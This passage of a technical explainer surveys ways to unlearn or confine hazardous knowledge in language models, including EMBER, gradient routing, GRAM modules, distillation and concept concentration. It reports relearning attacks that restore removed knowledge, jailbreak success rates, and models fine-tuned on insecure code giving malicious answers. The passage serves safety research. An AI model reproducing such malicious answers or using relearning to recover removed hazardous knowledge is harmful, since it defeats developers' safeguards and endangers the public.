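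3. Subtract those features from the embeddings of the tokens that contain them.

For a token's embedding e, the last step is

e ← e − δ·(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

where each z is a feature of the concept, y is its strength in that token, and δ sets how much to remove. With δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the part that the factorisation assigned to the concept. Larger values often worked better.

The researchers tested this on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. Editing only the embeddings lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 84.4 to 45.8 per cent. Adding noise of matching size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9 per cent, so the effect depended on which part of each embedding the method removed.

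The next table shows the results of combining EMBER with other methods in the same model. SNMF, the paper's own method for the MLP blocks, finds features by a similar factorisation and projects them out of the weights. "Neighbouring subjects" are topics close to the removed one, such as other fantasy novels when the concept is Harry Potter. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Concept, after unlearning | Concept, after relearning | Neighbouring subjects, multiple choice | Neighbouring subjects, open questions | MMLU |
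|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | – | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 59.3 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 | 56.1 | 60.4 |

Adding EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning by 23 points for RMU and 24 for CRISP. With SNMF and EMBER together, relearning restored only about 6 points of accuracy. EMBER helped less in Gemma-2-2B, where it lowered accuracy after relearning from 56 to 47 per cent for RMU and from 55 to 42 per cent for CRISP.

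This relearning test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, because the researchers fine-tuned on a few paragraphs about each concept. Those paragraphs could teach the model some of the answers, so part of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods much, because the researchers used the same test for all of them. After unlearning, the model answered open questions about the removed concept slightly more accurately with RMU and EMBER combined (8.1 per cent) than with RMU alone (4.2 per cent).

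### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The same table shows damage that would be hard to detect with a general benchmark. RMU lowered the MMLU score by less than 3 points, but accuracy on open questions about neighbouring subjects fell from 79.3 to 44.9 per cent. EMBER reduced this loss by a third, though the model still answered barely more than half of these questions correctly.

As with steering, multiple-choice tests such as WMDP and MMLU can understate the damage. After RMU, the model lost 14 points on neighbouring subjects when it chose from four options, and 34 when it had to write the answer itself.

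When the researchers removed a concept from a model, incoherent answers were most common for words closely tied to that concept. After they removed Harry Potter from Gemma with SNMF and EMBER, the model could still describe Prince Harry but no longer recognised the main character of the novels. After they removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined romance as a style of music and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The researchers saw the same pattern with methods that don't change the embeddings, so it isn't specific to EMBER.

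This is tolerable for Harry Potter, since few people need the word "Hogwarts" for anything else. The names of dangerous pathogens are just as closely tied to their subject, but doctors and vaccine researchers also use them. If the pattern holds for pathogens, unlearning would do the most harm to the model's answers to these people's questions. To prevent that, the developer would have to teach the model to distinguish legitimate from dangerous questions about the same organism, and a model that still answers the legitimate ones has kept much of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

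## Confining a concept during training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, in which hazardous knowledge may already share weights with the model's other knowledge. A developer can act earlier by leaving the hazardous knowledge out of the training text, or by training the model to store it in a part that is easy to delete. With the second method, the developer can still keep that part in copies for doctors and vaccine researchers who need the knowledge.

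### Filtering the training text

The simplest approach is to keep the concept out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier protections could, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

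Filters make mistakes, though. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier from that study caught 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data. A classifier that flagged text less readily would discard less data but let more hazardous text through.

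Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, such as a paper about a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information from a source like a search tool. Shilov and colleagues expect methods that delete part of a model to have the same weakness.

A third problem is that each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version with virology and one without has to pay to train two models.

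### Gradient routing

In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which controls which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask m(x) that depends on the text x:

θ ← θ − η · m(x) · ∇L(x)

Here θ is a weight, η is the step size and ∇L(x) is the gradient, which measures how changing the weight would affect the prediction error. When m(x) is 0, training on text x leaves the weight unchanged. If hazardous text can change only a reserved set of weights, the developer can set those weights to zero after training.

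Training can give the residual stream a preferred axis, which it otherwise lacks. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to the stream's first coordinate. Related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same coordinate although nobody had labelled them.

Shilov and colleagues developed this into a method for removing whole subjects, with a small slice of weights reserved in every layer. It treats text in one of three ways:

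- On text labelled as belonging to the target subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are zero, so the general weights learn to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole model predicts and learns as usual.

The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. This also disturbed learning in other parts of the network and still let some general weights learn from the target text. Shilov and colleagues instead block the weight updates directly.

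They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

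With its slice deleted, the routed model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model at any given level of general performance. The weak filter keeps articles on medicine and chemistry, which contain some biology, while the strict filter removes them. The routed model learned more about these neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, it needed 5 to 6 per cent more training compute than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

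Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations towards a meaningless vector. It took 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or deleting the slice. Deletion's small advantage over weak filtering may arise partly because it left the model slightly weaker overall. In the later stages, the model with the slice deleted relearned biology at a similar rate to a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general performance.

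### Unlabelled and mislabelled text

Routing would offer little over filtering if one missed document taught the general weights as much as a filtered model would learn from it. A simple calculation shows why it usually teaches them less. Suppose the model has learned a fact when g + s = 1, where g is the contribution of the general weights and s that of the reserved slice. The error is 1 − g − s, and each update raises the contributions it can change in proportion to this error. If a share q of the texts is unlabelled, s grows on every text and g only on the unlabelled ones. Learning stops at

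g = q/(1 + q), s = 1/(1 + q)

The general weights end up with a third of the fact when half the texts are unlabelled, and with about 1 per cent of it when 1 per cent are unlabelled. A filtered model trained for long enough on the same unlabelled texts would learn the whole fact, because it has no slice to reduce the error first.

In real networks, once the reserved slice specialises in the target subject, further text on that subject keeps strengthening it. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption (it is unrelated to the absorption of one sparse autoencoder feature by another). Shilov and colleagues later measured how much unlabelled text would change each weight in a trained model, relative to the weight's size. Text on the target subject mostly changed the reserved slice, even with no mask in place.

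To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After they deleted the slice, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7 per cent. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent while up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

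This protection depends on how the developer treats uncertain text. If a virology paper is treated as unlabelled, the slice is active and can learn from it. If a classifier confidently labels the paper as harmless, the slice is switched off and the general weights have to learn the material instead. The experiments moved missed text into the unlabelled group, which is the favourable case.

### GRAM

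Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing from one removable subject to several. AE Studio carried out the work in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons for each category to the MLP block of every layer. The block's output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h)

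where E₁ is the general MLP, which is always on, and each other E is a module that its switch m turns on (1) or off (0). Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. The label of the text decides which module is on during training, and the developer decides afterwards.

The general part matters because the modules see so little text. An earlier design had no general part, so each domain's full-size block had to learn ordinary language separately. In the researchers' comparison, that design scored 0.25 on general text, on a scale where an ordinary model scores 1.

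In the main experiment, the categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The model had 800 million parameters, and each module was a tenth as wide as the general MLP. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each category. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a configuration with virology but not cybersecurity.

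Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from text in one of the categories. In the actual runs, they were still updated on about half of the labelled batches in the 800-million-parameter model, and on 30 per cent in a smaller experiment on children's stories.

Roland and colleagues tested different amounts of freezing on the stories and measured the results with a score called the compute ratio. A score of 0.7 means that the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 70 per cent of the way through its training.

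| General weights learn from labelled text | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Completely freezing the rest of the model confines a topic best, but it also prevents those parameters from learning anything else from the text, such as the grammar, statistics and chemistry in a virology paper.

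When every module stayed off during training on general text, general performance was 0.98 with all modules off but fell to 0.87 when one was later enabled. GRAM therefore turns on a random module for some of the general text. Turning one on for all of it made the general weights depend on the modules, and general performance with all modules off fell to 0.79.

### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

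The next table compares GRAM with other methods on the stories, where four of the 48 topics had modules. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. For this comparison, the researchers trained a model without the four topics and then added a separate LoRA adapter for each. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget.

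| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored 0.77 on removed topics, close to the 0.78 of a filtered model, which was trained without those topics. Even complete removal would not bring the score to zero, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of English and of stories, which the other topics also teach. The filtered model's score is therefore the closest benchmark for complete removal, and by that standard GRAM's leakage on this test was negligible. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics are harder to interpret, because it was also worse at general stories.

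The results with real dual-use text were similar. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering's performance on general text, on the categories that were kept and on those that were removed, while relearning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations, whereas the other methods used no more compute than a single run.

However, the relearning test used little data. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about 500,000 tokens from each removed category, 1.3 per cent of what the ordinary model had been trained on, although they allowed up to 200 passes over them. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens to restore biology knowledge fully. A GRAM model that resists relearning in the small test might not resist an attacker with a library of virology papers, but neither would a filtered model.

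With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, whereas combining four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. This supports the idea that all 16 combinations of GRAM's modules are usable, though the researchers compared only five with filtered models.

The other advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM scored 0.60 on removed categories, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. To get these results, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10 to 1.25 per cent of the width of an ordinary MLP block. They also removed labels at random, which leaves open what happens when errors follow a pattern, such as when a classifier keeps missing virology written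 in informal language.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, training the larger models on more text. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering at every size. Deleting the modules set larger models further back relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and relearning restored less. A likely reason is that larger models learn more of what is specific to virology, which only specialised text can teach, while small models mostly learn general language from any text.

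The trend is less reassuring in absolute terms. The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with scale. The researchers acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed categories than smaller ones. Whether someone can misuse a model depends on this absolute ability rather than on the gap between the model and its unrestricted counterpart.

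The evidence is also weaker for the two largest model sizes, which had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on kept virology text rose above the trend, which the researchers attribute to a change in procedure. In smaller models, updates from general text diluted the modules' updates, so the researchers compensated by showing those models text from the four categories three or four times as often. At the largest size, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text.

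### What a developer has to know in advance

All these methods need a list of dangerous subjects before training begins. A developer who later realises that another subject is dangerous can't remove it by deleting a module. The experiments also identified subjects mostly by the source of a text, such as an archive of biomedical papers. There is no such archive for deception, which occurs in novels, news reports and court records, and a model needs to understand deception to follow any of these.

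The main results measure how well the models predict text, not what they can do. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They did check that deleting the slice raised the error on many biology tokens rather than on a few extreme ones. In GRAM, by contrast, the extra error was concentrated on relatively few tokens specific to the removed domain. Those tokens may reflect the specialist knowledge the developer wanted to remove, but average error can't establish whether a model can still produce one crucial step of a procedure.

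We also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could change the general weights so that they work without a module, or spread the module's knowledge to them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so.

Knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses is the hardest to confine. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For example, chemistry helps a model understand both drugs and poisons. If the general weights learn chemistry, the model keeps part of the dangerous ability even after the module for dangerous knowledge is deleted, and if they don't, the general model gets worse.

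### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer that already has a trained model can use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher). In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues first used unlearning to stop the teacher from showing the unwanted knowledge, then trained a randomly initialized student on the teacher's outputs. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the hidden knowledge, which was much harder to reteach to the student than to the teacher.

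This exploits the fact that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. The student never copies the teacher's weights, so knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs can't reach it. Tests for leakage are still necessary, because any knowledge that still affects the teacher's outputs can reach the student.

However, training a student from scratch can take almost as much compute as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the removal more robust, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the method matched a perfectly filtered model on synthetic tasks with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

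### Giving a concept a fixed direction

GRAM reserves neurons for a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reserve a direction instead. Before training, they choose a unit vector v for the concept. They scale every activation z to length 1 and, on a few labelled examples, add the penalty

1 − z·v

The penalty is zero when z points along v and grows as the angle between them increases. Another penalty keeps the activations of different examples from bunching together. The model can freely arrange anything that has no label.

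The test used an autoencoder that compressed colours into four or five numbers and rebuilt them. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to anchor the concept of red. Projecting red out of the activations raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the model produced grey instead. The errors for lime and purple did not change. The error for orange rose somewhat, as it should, because orange is partly red.

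Permanent removal was harder because setting the weights for the red dimension to zero also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, which the model represented using the same dimension. The researchers then added penalties that pushed all colours off the red axis early in training and later drew red back to it. In the best resulting model, deleting the dimension raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

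That was the most selective of 60 training runs, and selectivity varied much more for deletion than for projection. A colour is also an unusually easy concept because it has three coordinates, clear neighbours and an unambiguous label.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, names transformers as the next step. A transformer could represent a concept along the chosen direction in one layer and elsewhere in another, or an attention head could bring it back from another token. Labelled examples attract the concept to a direction, but they don't prevent the model from keeping a second copy. Gradient routing has a related weakness, since it controls where the model learns labelled text but not everything the general weights can infer from other text.

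### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Sometimes a developer doesn't mind a model knowing a concept, but doesn't want fine-tuning to make the model rely on it. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose. They find directions for the unwanted concept in the existing model and project them out of the activations during fine-tuning.

For one unit direction v, the later layers receive h − (h·v)v. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this projected activation, the gradient that reaches h is

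g − (g·v)v

Its component along v is zero. Strengthening the concept along v at that point therefore does not help the model fit the training examples, so the model has to fit them another way.

One test used models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such training can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Blocking the chosen directions reduced the rate of these answers about tenfold, without hurting performance on the coding task or changing the training data.

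The method depends on finding the right directions first. As with erasure, the model may also represent the concept along other directions, and fine-tuning can strengthen those. But the method can work without removing every trace of the concept, because it only has to make another solution easier to learn.

### Concept concentration

A harmful concept that is spread over the activations in a complicated way might be easier to control if training first gathered it into one direction. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their method, concept concentration, on this idea in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* A version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

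Yang and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that erasing harm without losing anything useful is possible in linear settings but not in general. Let h be an activation, z a label for whether a request is harmful, and r(h) the activation after erasure.

In the linear case, r is an affine map like LEACE's, r(h) = Ph + b. The condition for success is

Cov(r(h), z) = P · Cov(h, z) = 0

where Cov is the covariance, which measures linear association. For a yes-or-no label, this is the same as LEACE's condition of equal class means, and a projection can always achieve it.

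In the general case, r can be any function, and r(h) must be statistically independent of z, so that no classifier can recover the label. Yang and colleagues assume only that h and z are initially dependent, and they measure damage by the average squared change to h. According to their theorem, the function that does the least damage is a constant, which replaces every activation with the average. Erasing the concept of harm this way would also erase all the other information in the activations.

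The two halves have different standards. Zero covariance prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the concept, as in the four-coordinate example at the beginning. Linear erasure achieves full independence only under stronger assumptions, such as harmful and harmless activations having the same distribution except for a shift in their average. Even then, it also removes any useful information along the same direction.

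The general theorem, as worded, is also too strong, because a constant isn't always the best eraser. Suppose h = (z, w), where z and w are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The function r(h) = (0, w) is independent of z, and its average squared change to h is 1. Replacing h with its average, (0, 0), gives an average squared change of 2.

The conclusion holds for some representations. Suppose h is a single number that equals z nine times out of ten and −z otherwise. Any function of h either gives the same output for both values of h, which makes it constant, or gives different outputs, which reveal something about z. So no eraser can be guaranteed to preserve useful information in every representation. How much useful information an eraser must destroy in a particular model depends on how much the harmful and useful information overlap in that model.

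Nonlinear erasers are still improving. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) restrict each change to the region where a model's natural activations lie, assuming that this protects other information. They report the best nonlinear erasure so far, in tests on 13 language models and on image embeddings.

Concept concentration changes the training data instead. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the refusals in 10,000 harmful examples so that each one names the harmful concepts in the request, checks whether any are unsafe, and then refuses. They mixed these with 60,000 helpful examples. They hope that a model trained to name harm explicitly will represent it along one direction.

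A second theorem supports this for a simplified model with one linear classifier for harm and another for refusal. Once training has settled, the covariance between the activations and the harm label lies along the direction that the harm classifier reads. But with a yes-or-no label, this covariance is a single vector in any representation, so the theorem shows only that the classifier reads along that vector. It does not rule out a nonlinear trace of harm in the rest of the activation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model has no such separate classifiers.

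They tested the data with LoFiT, which learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. The table gives the average percentage success rate of six kinds of jailbreak. The middle row shows results for data from an earlier method that also trains models to reason about safety before answering.

| Training data for LoFiT | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 44.9 | 40.0 |
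| Earlier safety reasoning | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| Concept concentration | 10.4 | 16.9 |

The improvement over ordinary refusals is large, and the models didn't achieve it by refusing everything. Llama's average score on mathematics and coding rose slightly, from 43.6 to 44.3 per cent, and Qwen refused 21.2 per cent of a set of safe requests, down from 32.8 per cent. But the earlier reasoning data had already produced about four-fifths of the improvement in Llama and more than nine-tenths in Qwen. Most of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about safety before answering, regardless of how this affects the geometry.

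Naming the particular concepts seems to help. When the researchers replaced the names with a fixed phrase about ethical violations, every kind of jailbreak succeeded more often. Their evidence that harm became more linear is a plot of the activations along their main axes of variation, where harmful and helpful requests separate more clearly than before. The trained model still has the concept of harm, since it has to recognise and name what is harmful in a request before it can refuse.
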